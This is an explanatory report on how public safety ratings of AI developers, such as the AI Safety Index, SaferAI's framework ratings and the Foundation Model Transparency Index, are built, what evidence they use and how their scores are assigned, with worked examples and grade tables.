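# Public safety ratings of AI developers: how the scores are built and how they should change with new evidence

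## What public safety ratings of AI developers measure and who publishes them

A public safety rating, or index, of AI developers compares the companies building advanced AI on how responsibly they handle its risks, or on how much they tell the public about what they do. The raters are mostly nonprofit organisations and university researchers. They work largely from documents the companies publish, and give each company a percentage or a letter grade. For instance, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, gave Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a C+ and the French developer Mistral an F in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

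### From single items to one grade

Most of these ratings are built in much the same way. The smallest unit is the indicator, one item that the rater looks up or judges for every company, such as whether it has a whistleblowing policy. The rater scores related indicators together as a dimension (called a "domain" in the AI Safety Index), such as risk assessment or governance, and combines the dimension scores into an overall score. A rubric is the written description of what earns each level on a scale. A weight is the share of the overall score that an indicator or dimension carries.

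The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (July 2025) shows how indicator scores from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, feed into a company's overall score. Anthropic got 25% on whether it has named an owner for every key risk, 0% on whether it has a management-level risk committee that meets regularly, 75% for its rules on go/no-go decisions and 75% for its procedures for escalating incidents. These four indicators have equal weight, so they average to 44% for decision-making. Decision-making is a quarter of the risk governance dimension, where Anthropic scored 48% with the other parts included, and risk governance is a quarter of the overall score.

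A risk committee counts for a quarter of a quarter of a quarter of the overall score, or about 1.6%, so Anthropic would have gained less than two points by setting up a flawless one. When a company's score moves by a point or so, a single committee can account for the change.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of company document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models, including those it has not yet built. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, these policies usually include conditions for halting development, the timing of tests, arrangements for oversight and a procedure for updating the policy. A developer publishes a system card, also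 called a model card, with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit on AI in Seoul. These frameworks began as voluntary policies and now have some legal force. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

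### Rating a company and testing a model

A rating of a developer is different from a safety test of a model, though the two are easy to confuse, particularly since some of the tests also have "safety index" in their names. A model test measures how one release of one model responds to a set of tasks. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced such a test on 1 December 2026. The company sends each model harmful requests and harmless requests on the same subjects. It then combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. The test's stated aim is to help users and decision-makers choose a model.

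Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is another public record of model tests, with 17 benchmarks and a separate report for each of 78 models. One benchmark measures how often an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. The figure is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Whitehead (2026) was probably describing this tracker in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a news item of 2 December on the large differences in how leading models behave when they act as autonomous agents.

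Numbers like these are much more direct evidence about a product than any company rating, but they leave out most of what a company rating covers. A test of Gemini cannot show who at Google DeepMind has the power to stop a release. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index could not tell which internal body there, if any, can halt deployment independently of the executives. A company's grade can also fall for reasons unrelated to how its model answers requests. The index's reviewers marked the industry's turn to military work as an emerging harm, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that this is a judgement about company policy, not evidence that military use by itself makes a model unsafe.

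Four of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index are results on outside safety benchmarks, so model tests count directly toward a company's grade. Other indicators cover whether the company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it gives independent experts meaningful access before release. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though doubts persist about the state of the science and the independence of the field. A company can therefore earn credit for giving evaluators access while the value of their tests is still disputed.

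### The main ratings and their latest results

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has the widest scope of the main ratings. Its fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six dimensions. The institute's staff gathered evidence available up to a cut-off of 3 June 2026, partly through a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then gave each company a letter grade for each dimension they were qualified to judge. The institute averaged their grades within each dimension, then averaged the six dimensions into an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

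| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
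| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Grades are lowest for "existential safety", which means preparedness for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Six of the nine companies fail it. The order of the companies also changes from column to column. Meta is fourth overall but behind both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on current harms, which covers benchmark results, safeguards, privacy, incidents and military use. A reader who cares mainly about how today's products behave would therefore get a different ranking from the overall one.

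The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025 and scored eight companies, from 2.67 for Anthropic to 0.98 for Alibaba Cloud. By the beginning of December 2026, the institute had not published a winter edition to follow the summer one, which it still listed among its recent projects.

SaferAI's ratings are narrower and more detailed. They cover only the safety frameworks, so they measure what companies have committed to in writing. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted indicators in four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. They give a score for each of the 780 pairs of company and indicator, along with quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers who disagree with a rating can find exactly where.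 Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

These percentages are low partly because SaferAI took its indicators from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% on this scale means that the framework does not mention a principle, and 100% means exemplary implementation. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculate a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of its competitors on every indicator. A company could reach that score by adopting practices that already exist, so the median of 18% is harder to excuse by the field's youth alone.

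SaferAI also keeps an online ranking, which it last updated in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute. The 34% and 8% figures come from the 2025 study and may differ from those in the ranking.

How well a company rates can depend a good deal on whether its commitments or its conduct are being scored. In SaferAI's July 2025 score sheet, xAI has 23% for risk governance, ahead of Google DeepMind at 16%. In the Summer 2026 index, xAI has an F for governance and Google DeepMind a C-. Some of the difference may be real change over the year between them, but the two ratings also used different criteria. SaferAI scored the risk owners, committees and procedures set out in a document, so a company can do well with a carefully written policy. The index's panel looked at legal structure, whistleblowing policies and how the company has treated employees who raise concerns.

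The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. Researchers at Stanford, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton have produced the index since 2023. The December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators. IBM leads with 95, xAI and Midjourney share last place with 14, and the mean is 41. Many of the indicators cover topics such as training data, the model's size and architecture, and how people use it. Google, OpenAI and four other companies earned no points for basic information about their models.

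A high score here means that outsiders can see more of what a company does, not that the company is careful. IBM could in principle run its safety programme badly and keep its score of 95 by publishing everything about it. Openness still matters because every other rating relies on it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it must assume official company reports are truthful.

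The fourth rating, AI Lab Watch, is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. An archived copy of the site from July 2025 (Stein-Perlman, 2025) shows scores for seven companies across seven weighted categories. Anthropic has the highest overall score at 27%, followed by Google DeepMind at 21% and OpenAI at 17%, with DeepSeek last at 1%. Category scores vary more than the totals. On planning for dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind has 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%; on sharing information about risks, OpenAI has 32% and Google DeepMind 13%. Stein-Perlman has not updated the site since 15 September 2025, so it is now useful mainly for its design and as a record of that time.

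"I don't feel great about the numbers," Stein-Perlman wrote when announcing the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), adding that he mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. Another, who had helped design the site, defended the numbers as a way to show people where the interesting content is. The percentages are a decent guide to where companies differ, but they don't reliably show how safe any company is in absolute terms.

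Anthropic comes first in three of the four ratings, with 2.66, 34% and 27%, but these figures have no common unit, so averaging them would not make sense. The three results are also not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the safety-frameworks dimension, though its own panel did the scoring. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research for another dimension. When two of these ratings agree about a company, part of the agreement may come from shared evidence.

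### Who uses the ratings

The publishers mostly want to change how companies behave. The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to create reputational pressure against the commercial incentive to cut corners, and to help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments. The Stanford index has a similar purpose for openness.

Stelling and colleagues list more users. Regulators can check whether a framework meets legal requirements and where the law has gaps. Investors can judge their exposure to AI-related risks, and businesses that build on someone else's model can see what liabilities they might inherit. Campaigners can cite the findings when they ask for new rules. The companies themselves can use a low score on a specific indicator to see what to fix, and a rival's high score on it as evidence that the fix is practical.

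Different uses call for different parts of a rating. A regulator checking a framework needs the individual indicators and the quotations behind them, and has little use for the overall score. An investor comparing nine companies may start from the overall score but would also want the governance grades. A firm choosing a model for its customer-service software is probably better off with the model tests.

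It is harder to establish how much any of this influences the companies. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed out that more than half of the companies now fill it in, after little initial interest. But Tegmark is not a neutral source, and filling in a survey is a small commitment for a company. According to the same edition of the index, the four top-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger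 thresholds.

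## Deciding what to rate and gathering the evidence

Before gathering evidence, a rater has to decide what the score will describe. The score could cover what a company has promised in writing, what it does in practice, how much it discloses, how its models behave, or what harm they have caused. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, which is one reason raters disagree.

### Five things a rating can measure

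Written commitments are the easiest to compare. The documents are public, and anyone can check a score against the text. They also let outsiders judge a plan before the danger it deals with has appeared. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything companies had made public, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues narrowed this to safety frameworks alone, for three reasons:

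- A framework is a standing commitment, while a system card or a paper may record something the company did once.
- Companies publish very different amounts, so counting everything could favour the larger ones.
- System cards vary in detail, even between models from the same company, which makes consistent scoring difficult.

Anthropic is an example of why standing commitments matter. In 2022 it described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of faults to look for. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a rater can't tell whether Anthropic still does it or tried it once and stopped. The worry about publication volume is more debatable, since careful companies publish detailed test results.

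Raters can't tell from a framework whether the company follows it. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. SaferAI's method also doesn't measure whether a commitment is adequate. A company could set a danger threshold too high to detect danger in time and still get credit for having one.

Actual practices are closer to what most readers want to know, which is whether the company ran the tests and whether anyone there can stop a release. But outsiders see only the practices that a company shows them or that somebody leaks. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their model weights, the files that contain the trained model, so the Future of Life Institute can't assess it and looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. That is a different subject, because a company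 can test carefully whether its model would help hackers and still guard its own servers badly.

Openness doesn't prove that a developer is careful, but it is easier to rate than care because a fact is either public or it isn't. Rating openness also shows which facts are missing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the thirteen companies adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Without this disclosure, an outsider can't tell how much of a high test score comes from the model having seen the questions before.

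Outsiders can measure the behaviour of a released model without the developer's help. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, did this for the public ranking announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found a hundredfold gap between leading models' safeguards. Outsiders can't run such tests on models that a company uses only internally, and the results are weak evidence of how the company will handle its next model.

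Real harm matters most to the public and is the hardest of the five to count. For its Summer 2026 edition, the AI Safety Index kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, one on major incidents and the company's response to them, and one on military use. The Future of Life Institute thinks the index's evidence still understates the harm, because effects such as AI-associated psychosis or damage to education are hard to attribute to one company. A company with hundreds of millions of users will also tend to collect more complaints than a small one with an equally safe product. A clean record is weak evidence that a company will avoid the kinds of catastrophe that no company has yet caused.

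The AI Safety Index uses all five kinds of evidence. Its safety-frameworks dimension covers commitments, risk assessment covers tests that companies have run, information sharing covers openness, and current harms covers both model behaviour and incidents. This lets one kind of evidence correct another. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for example, scored reasonably well for quality, but the reviewers also looked beyond the policy and marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company.

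An overall grade that combines several things doesn't measure any one of them. A small team is probably better off rating one thing thoroughly, as SaferAI does. A rater who does combine several should at least publish the parts separately.

### Choosing the companies

The Future of Life Institute chose which companies to rate by starting from the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' preferences, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also considered whether a company was still investing in advanced models, and it required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained research. DeepSeek released V4 after the selection date, and the evidence given to the reviewers covers that model.

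Mistral is new to this edition and the only European company in it, so it was probably included under the regional rule. It ranked last, which the institute contrasts with Europe's strong regulation, but a company chosen partly for its location may simply have fewer resources than its competitors. A rater should state which rule it used to include each company.

Stelling and colleagues instead rated only the companies that had signed the 2024 Seoul commitments and then published a framework as promised. Six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had not published one, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published. This makes sense for a study of frameworks, but it leaves out the companies that did least. Cohere ranks last with 8% for a thin document, while Mistral has no score because it published nothing. Stelling and colleagues name the missing companies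 in a footnote, but they would be better placed directly under the ranking, where readers comparing scores would see them.

The Transparency Index depended partly on companies agreeing to take part. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices. Seven agreed, down from fourteen the year before. The team scored six more without their help because of their importance: Anthropic and xAI as technical leaders, DeepSeek and Alibaba for China, Mistral for Europe and Midjourney for image models. The other ten have no score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency doesn't suit firms that sell to businesses, and a third that its team was too busy.

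Microsoft declined and has no score, while xAI sent no report and shares last place. The team had reasons for treating them differently, but companies can learn that refusing to cooperate sometimes lets them avoid a score. It would be safer to choose the companies by a published rule before contacting any of them, and to score every one whether or not it cooperates.

### Where the evidence comes from

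Most of the evidence for the AI Safety Index comes from desk research: system cards, research papers, policies, blog posts, interviews and testimony to governments. These sources provide much more evidence about some companies than others. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes tests of whether the model could help someone make known biological or chemical weapons, in which nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed it. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral on the same subject read "Not Mentioned".

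A survey can fill some of the gaps. The Future of Life Institute emailed its questions to the companies on 20 April 2026, about six weeks before its cutoff for evidence. The survey has 35 questions according to the institute's methodology, but 34 according to the survey's introduction. Its sections add up to 34, with sixteen questions on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on internal use of models, and nine on safety practices and teams.

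Most questions are multiple choice, often with options that run from weak to strong. In one, companies report the longest time that any outside tester had continuous access to the model, with options from less than a week to more than five weeks. Fixed options make the answers comparable and leave less room for vague assurances. The institute publishes every answer and asks companies to leave out confidential information. This loses some detail, but employees and competitors can see what a company has claimed and object if it is false.

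The 2026 survey was the first to ask about each outside tester's financial and governance ties to the company and commercial dependence on it. OpenAI listed only METR and the American and British government institutes as testers with no financial ties to it. Google DeepMind wrote that it pays its testers, but that the payment doesn't depend on their conclusions. A yes-or-no question about whether outsiders tested the model would not have revealed these differences.

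The survey's questions were about each company's most capable public model, but its list of models was out of date and included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered about GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro anyway, but another company might have answered about the older model on the list, so future surveys should avoid this mismatch.

The second problem is that readers can take a ticked box to mean more than the company intended. The survey asked whether the released model was the same version that had gone through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind ticked the option for having changed the model afterwards and described all the changes in its documentation. In the text box, it added that the changes were very minor and that the model card summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them, and it pointed to a fuller report released with the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. The grading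 sheet given to reviewers repeats the ticked option without this qualification, though the reviewers also received the full survey answers.

Companies can also report the evidence themselves in a fixed format. For the Transparency Index, seven companies had four weeks, extendable by up to two, to report on each of the 100 indicators. Stanford CRFM (2025) has published these reports alongside the six its own team wrote. In the 2024 edition, asking for reports led companies to disclose new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Companies that write their own reports also score considerably higher. This may be partly because they know where their information is, and partly because more open companies agree to take part.

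The team then sent all thirteen companies their draft scores, regardless of who had written the report, and gave them a week for a first response. According to Wan and colleagues, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average, and the final scores were 9.7 points higher than the drafts, a large change given an average final score of about 41. Some of the increase came from correcting the team's oversights and some from new disclosure. A rater who skips this step will probably publish some scores that are too low.

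One advantage of benchmark results is that the companies don't write them. The AI Safety Index uses four sources of benchmark results: two from Stanford, one from the TrustLLM project and one from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. These benchmarks apply the same tests to different companies' models, but a good result is only a minimum requirement. One reviewer described passing them as "basic functionality", and several pointed out that products with strong scores still cause serious harm.

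Journalism and court filings are often the only public source for what a company would rather not discuss, such as retaliation against an employee. The weight of evidence from a lawsuit depends on how far the case has progressed. The reviewers cited both the lawsuit in which Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time and the $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. The finding against Meta carries more weight because the jury heard both sides, while the allegation against OpenAI is one party's account.

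### Which sources to trust

The Future of Life Institute used companies' own documents instead of secondary reporting wherever it could. This is the right way to establish what a company has promised, since the policy itself is better evidence than a news summary of it. It is less convincing as a way to establish what a company does, because the company has the most to gain from a good grade.

For claims about conduct, a more useful ranking starts with court findings, official records of what an authority did, and tests by outsiders with no financial tie to the company. A company's statements against its own interest come next. For example, OpenAI told the institute that outside safety tests of its model finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, and it had no obvious reason to invent that. Well-documented journalism can rank about as high, especially when it relies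 on internal documents or named witnesses. Favourable statements that outsiders cannot check should rank lower, and untested allegations lower still. A rater may use both but should label them as such.

The ratings rely heavily on unchecked favourable statements that companies make about themselves. The Future of Life Institute assumes official reports are truthful, so a false statement raises a grade as much as a true one until somebody exposes it. Such a grade therefore reflects how the company would rate if its account of itself were accurate.

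Companies have more reason to overstate their safety work than to understate it, so errors probably make grades too high more often than too low. A grade can still be too low if a company does more internally than it publishes.

The obvious remedy is an outside audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. Illinois's SB 315 includes requirements for independent audits. For now, according to the index's reviewers, almost no company has a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, so a rater usually has no auditor's report to compare with the company's own.

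### AI agents as research assistants

Searching thousands of pages for 100 facts about each company is slow, so the Transparency Index team tested whether an AI agent could help. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 and searched for information about the six companies that had not written their own reports. Team members searched the same kinds of sources separately. Team annotators then compared the results for each indicator and recorded whether the people or the agent had found more.

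The agent did better than the people overall. Wan and colleagues report that, on average, it found additional information on 13 indicators per company and missed something the people found on 8. It did better for five of the six companies and tied for Alibaba, where each side found more on 16 indicators.

The agent was good at collecting scattered facts about how companies distribute their models and monitor their use, and it found more than the people did on 3 to 14 of these indicators per company. It added almost nothing on training data and computing power, where it missed up to 8 indicators. The team attributes this to the fact that finding such information usually requires a close reading of a few long documents.

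People still reviewed every item the agent found. The team's mistakes were mostly oversights, but the agent both overlooked things and returned passages that only looked relevant, which often took an expert to spot. A company can point out missed facts when it replies to its draft score, but it has no reason to correct a false find in its favour and probably won't. Anthropic was also one of the six companies, which is another good reason not to leave the final decision to its model. Newer models would probably miss less, but a rater would still need to check that each passage supports the claim.

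### Keeping an evidence register

With this many kinds of source, a rater needs a register: a table with one entry for each factual claim that could affect a score. An entry should hold at least the claim, its source, who attests it, and whether the company disputes it. "Who attests it" is separate from the source because a newspaper may report an allegation without vouching for it. The grading sheets for the AI Safety Index come close to this in their pages on military use, where they mark some entries as disputed by the company. Here are two of those entries, rearranged as a register would hold them:

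| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Military use of AI | Military use of AI |
| Claim | Z.ai advances China's military modernisation through AI research | Alibaba gives technical support to Chinese military operations against US targets |
| Source | Federal Register notice of January 2025, adding Z.ai to a US trade blacklist | *Financial Times* report of November 2025 on a White House memo |
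| Who attests it | The US Commerce Department | The memo; the newspaper could not verify the claim |
| Company's position | Disputes it: the decision lacks "a factual basis" | Disputes it: "completely false" |
| Not in dispute | The US government blacklisted the company | The newspaper reported the memo |

The last row matters most for scoring. Both companies deny the alleged military ties, but Z.ai's blacklisting is an official act with legal consequences, and a scorer can count it as a fact without accepting the government's reason for it. The Alibaba entry rests on a memo that the newspaper described but could not confirm. Recording both entries as "alleged military ties, denied" would hide this difference.

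Recording a company's position also requires more options than yes and no. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about allegations that it helps China's military. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the reported use of its model in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and the US military was still investigating when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work partly because of that reported link, so readers should be able to see that it was unconfirmed at the time.

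The register should also include survey answers in the company's own words. Google DeepMind, for example, ticked a box but qualified its answer in a remark about the model card, and quoting that remark would have preserved the qualification.

### Reading the evidence against local rules

A lack of voluntary commitments can mean different things in different countries. American companies commonly publish such commitments, and Chinese companies publish fewer. The Future of Life Institute thinks this may partly reflect China's system, in which the government sets expectations through laws, technical standards and drafts of future rules. It isn't obvious whether a company is more likely to keep its own voluntary promise or to follow a draft rule that isn't yet in force. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each dimension and left them to judge.

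The summaries sort the rules by how binding they are. Under national laws and regulations, regulators can impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover and can suspend a service. Technical standards are formally voluntary, but regulators use some of them to judge whether a company has met its binding duties. Drafts impose no duties, though companies may prepare for them. China has binding rules on labelling AI-generated content, so a Chinese company without a voluntary labelling policy may still label its output because the law requires it.

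The sheets also set indicators beside the EU's Code of Practice and three US state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) where these apply. This shows which good practices are voluntary and which the law may already require. For example, the indicator on testing for dangerous capabilities appears next to the state laws' requirement that companies publish a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model.

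The institute treated the mapping as background and did not use it to set grading thresholds. This avoids penalising companies for following a different legal system, but it leaves each reviewer to decide how much credit companies should get for obeying the law.

The mapping doesn't always help the Chinese companies, either. No binding national rule in China explicitly covers the extreme risks of advanced AI. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk applications, but the rule doesn't apply to the models of Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba because the companies are based elsewhere. All three got an F for risk assessment, and they had no legal duty to test that the reviewers could have counted in place of the missing reports.

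## Turning evidence into a score for each dimension

After recording the evidence in the register, raters have to score it. The Transparency Index uses a hundred yes-or-no questions about each company and counts the yeses. SaferAI rates each company on a written scale for every indicator. In the AI Safety Index, experts review all the evidence and assign letter grades.

### Counting yes-or-no indicators

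A company earns a point on the Transparency Index for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough, so most of the work of scoring is defining "enough". Wan and colleagues give every indicator a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. The web crawling indicator, for instance, requires the name of the company's crawler and an explanation of how websites can opt out, so a general promise to respect publishers' wishes would not earn the point.

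Scorers are less likely to disagree when a question is narrow. Two indicators in earlier editions called for a description of the model's risks. The 2025 edition replaced them with one that calls for the list of risks the developer considered while building the model. Scorers can usually agree on whether a list exists, whereas they could easily disagree about whether a vague paragraph "describes" a risk.

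Yes-or-no scoring makes it hard to reward partial answers. One indicator covers how the people who produce training data are paid, where they live and what protections they have. If a company must disclose all three to earn the point, one that discloses two gets zero, the same as one that discloses none. The rater could split the indicator into three, but then data labour would count for three points instead of one.

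Answering "none" can also count as disclosure. In the 2024 edition, several companies revealed that they used no human labour to create training data, and the team counted this as new information. That is reasonable when rating openness, but it would be a bad rule for rating safety, because a company could earn a point by stating that it never tests for dangerous capabilities.

Yes-or-no scores can show whether one developer's lead over another depends on how the indicators are weighted, which totals alone can't show. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic discloses enough on every indicator where OpenAI does, except rewards for reporting AI flaws and the policy on keeping and deleting user data. Anthropic also discloses enough on some indicators where OpenAI doesn't, so it would stay ahead under almost any choice of weights.

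Disputes with companies are also fairly easy to settle, because a company that disagrees can point to the page where it disclosed the fact. For the first edition in 2023, the team scored ten companies from public information and let them rebut the scores before publication. This process developed into the later exchanges over draft scores.

### SaferAI's graded rubric

SaferAI uses seven levels, and its scorers apply them to each of the 65 indicators:

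| Level | What the safety framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the subject |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some information, but sparse and undeveloped |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including difficult cases |
| 100% | Exemplary treatment of every aspect |

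The steps are smaller at the ends than in the middle because, as Stelling and colleagues explain, distinguishing nothing from very little takes more precision than distinguishing between two middling answers. Scorers often use the bottom step. For example, all twelve companies have 0% or 10% on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk. Amazon got 10% because it wrote that expert testers give it "early insights into emerging critical capabilities", but it didn't commit to any search for unfamiliar risks. If the lowest score above zero were 25%, a scorer would have to give Amazon either no credit or too much.

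The percentages are still a convention. Nobody has shown that going from 25% to 50% is as large an improvement as going from 50% to 75%, but averaging the percentages counts the two as equal.

General descriptions like "important gaps" would leave a lot to the scorer's judgment, so each indicator also has a checklist. The checklist for how often a company repeats its tests requires a schedule based on both time and growth in training compute, with reasons for the chosen frequency. Anthropic specifies both kinds of interval and scores 100%. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scores 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Magic, which builds coding models, scores 50% for testing every quarter. Most of the other companies score 10% or less.

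Another scorer would probably arrive at similar levels there, but that is less likely for the indicator on whether a company has a "strong tone from the top". On that indicator, Cohere has 10% for a brief mention of security controls, and Magic has 25% for a few sentences about catastrophic risk.

SaferAI also scores "we may" below "we will", because a company that only says what it may do hasn't given outsiders much of a plan to judge. The penalty isn't always easy to see in the results. OpenAI and xAI both score 50% on the indicator about halting development when safeguards fall short, although OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its highest capability level and xAI writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". But OpenAI's halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and it doesn't have to show that they work. The scale has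 only one level between 25% and 75%, so quite different weaknesses can get the same score.

For some indicators, a company gets the higher of two alternative scores. It can show that its protection against model theft is good enough by describing and testing the measures itself, or by having outsiders verify them. OpenAI scores 50% for its description and 25% for its evidence that the measures suffice. Weighted at 60% and 40%, these give a combined score of 40%. Its plans for outside verification score only 25%, so the 40% counts. If those plans had scored 75%, the indicator's score would have been 75%. A company therefore doesn't lose points for choosing a different route to the same goal, but one that does both well gets no extra credit for the lower-scoring route.

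### A worked example: defining acceptable risk

One indicator asks whether the company has said, at least in words, how much risk it is willing to accept. The checklist wants a clear and explicit limit for each kind of risk, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. A description of an unacceptable scenario also counts. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI and Google DeepMind as follows:

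| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Calls a harm severe if it means "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Also describes scenarios such as a new pathogen that could kill millions. | Says that models at certain capability levels "may pose heightened risk of severe harm", but doesn't define severe harm. |
| Level | 50% | 10% |
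| Reason | The scenarios imply what OpenAI won't accept, and the definition earns partial credit. But OpenAI doesn't tie the definition to its capability thresholds or say how many thousands it means. | The capability levels imply a limit, but it depends on vague words such as "severe" and "acceptable". The company also sets no limit for misalignment, the risk of a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. |

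The large gap seems fair because outsiders could use OpenAI's definition, but not Google DeepMind's, to decide whether a given disaster counts as severe.

Amazon's 25% is harder to explain. Amazon refers to "severe public safety risks" but doesn't state a limit either, so the scorers again inferred one from its capability thresholds. The difference may be that Google DeepMind explicitly excludes misalignment, but Amazon's framework doesn't cover loss of control at all. A second scorer could reasonably have put the two companies at the same level.

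Higher up the scale, too, a company can score better on this indicator by leaving a difficult risk out of its framework. xAI gives figures for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage), but it scored 50% because it sets no limit for loss of control. Meta scored 75% for listing catastrophic outcomes in every area its framework covers. It didn't need a limit for loss of control because its framework covers just cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

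The rubric partly corrects for this with a separate indicator that measures how many of the known risks a framework covers. xAI scores 50% on that indicator and Meta 25%, and it carries about twice as much weight in the overall score. Rubric designers should look for cases where leaving something out helps on one indicator, and check that it hurts more on another.

Two companion indicators measure whether a company defines acceptable risk in numbers. A full definition would state both a probability and an amount of harm, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company gives one. OpenAI scores 10% and 0% on these indicators, which bring its average for defining acceptable risk to 20%. Google DeepMind scores 0% on both and averages 3%. The 40-point gap in the table makes a difference of slightly less than one point in the overall scores.

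### Expert judgement in the AI Safety Index

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index grade whole dimensions rather than individual indicators. On 3 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent them the evidence, sorted by company and indicator, with grading scales based on absolute standards. An A therefore requires good practice, not just being the best of a weak group. Each reviewer then chose one letter per company for a dimension and could add a short justification.

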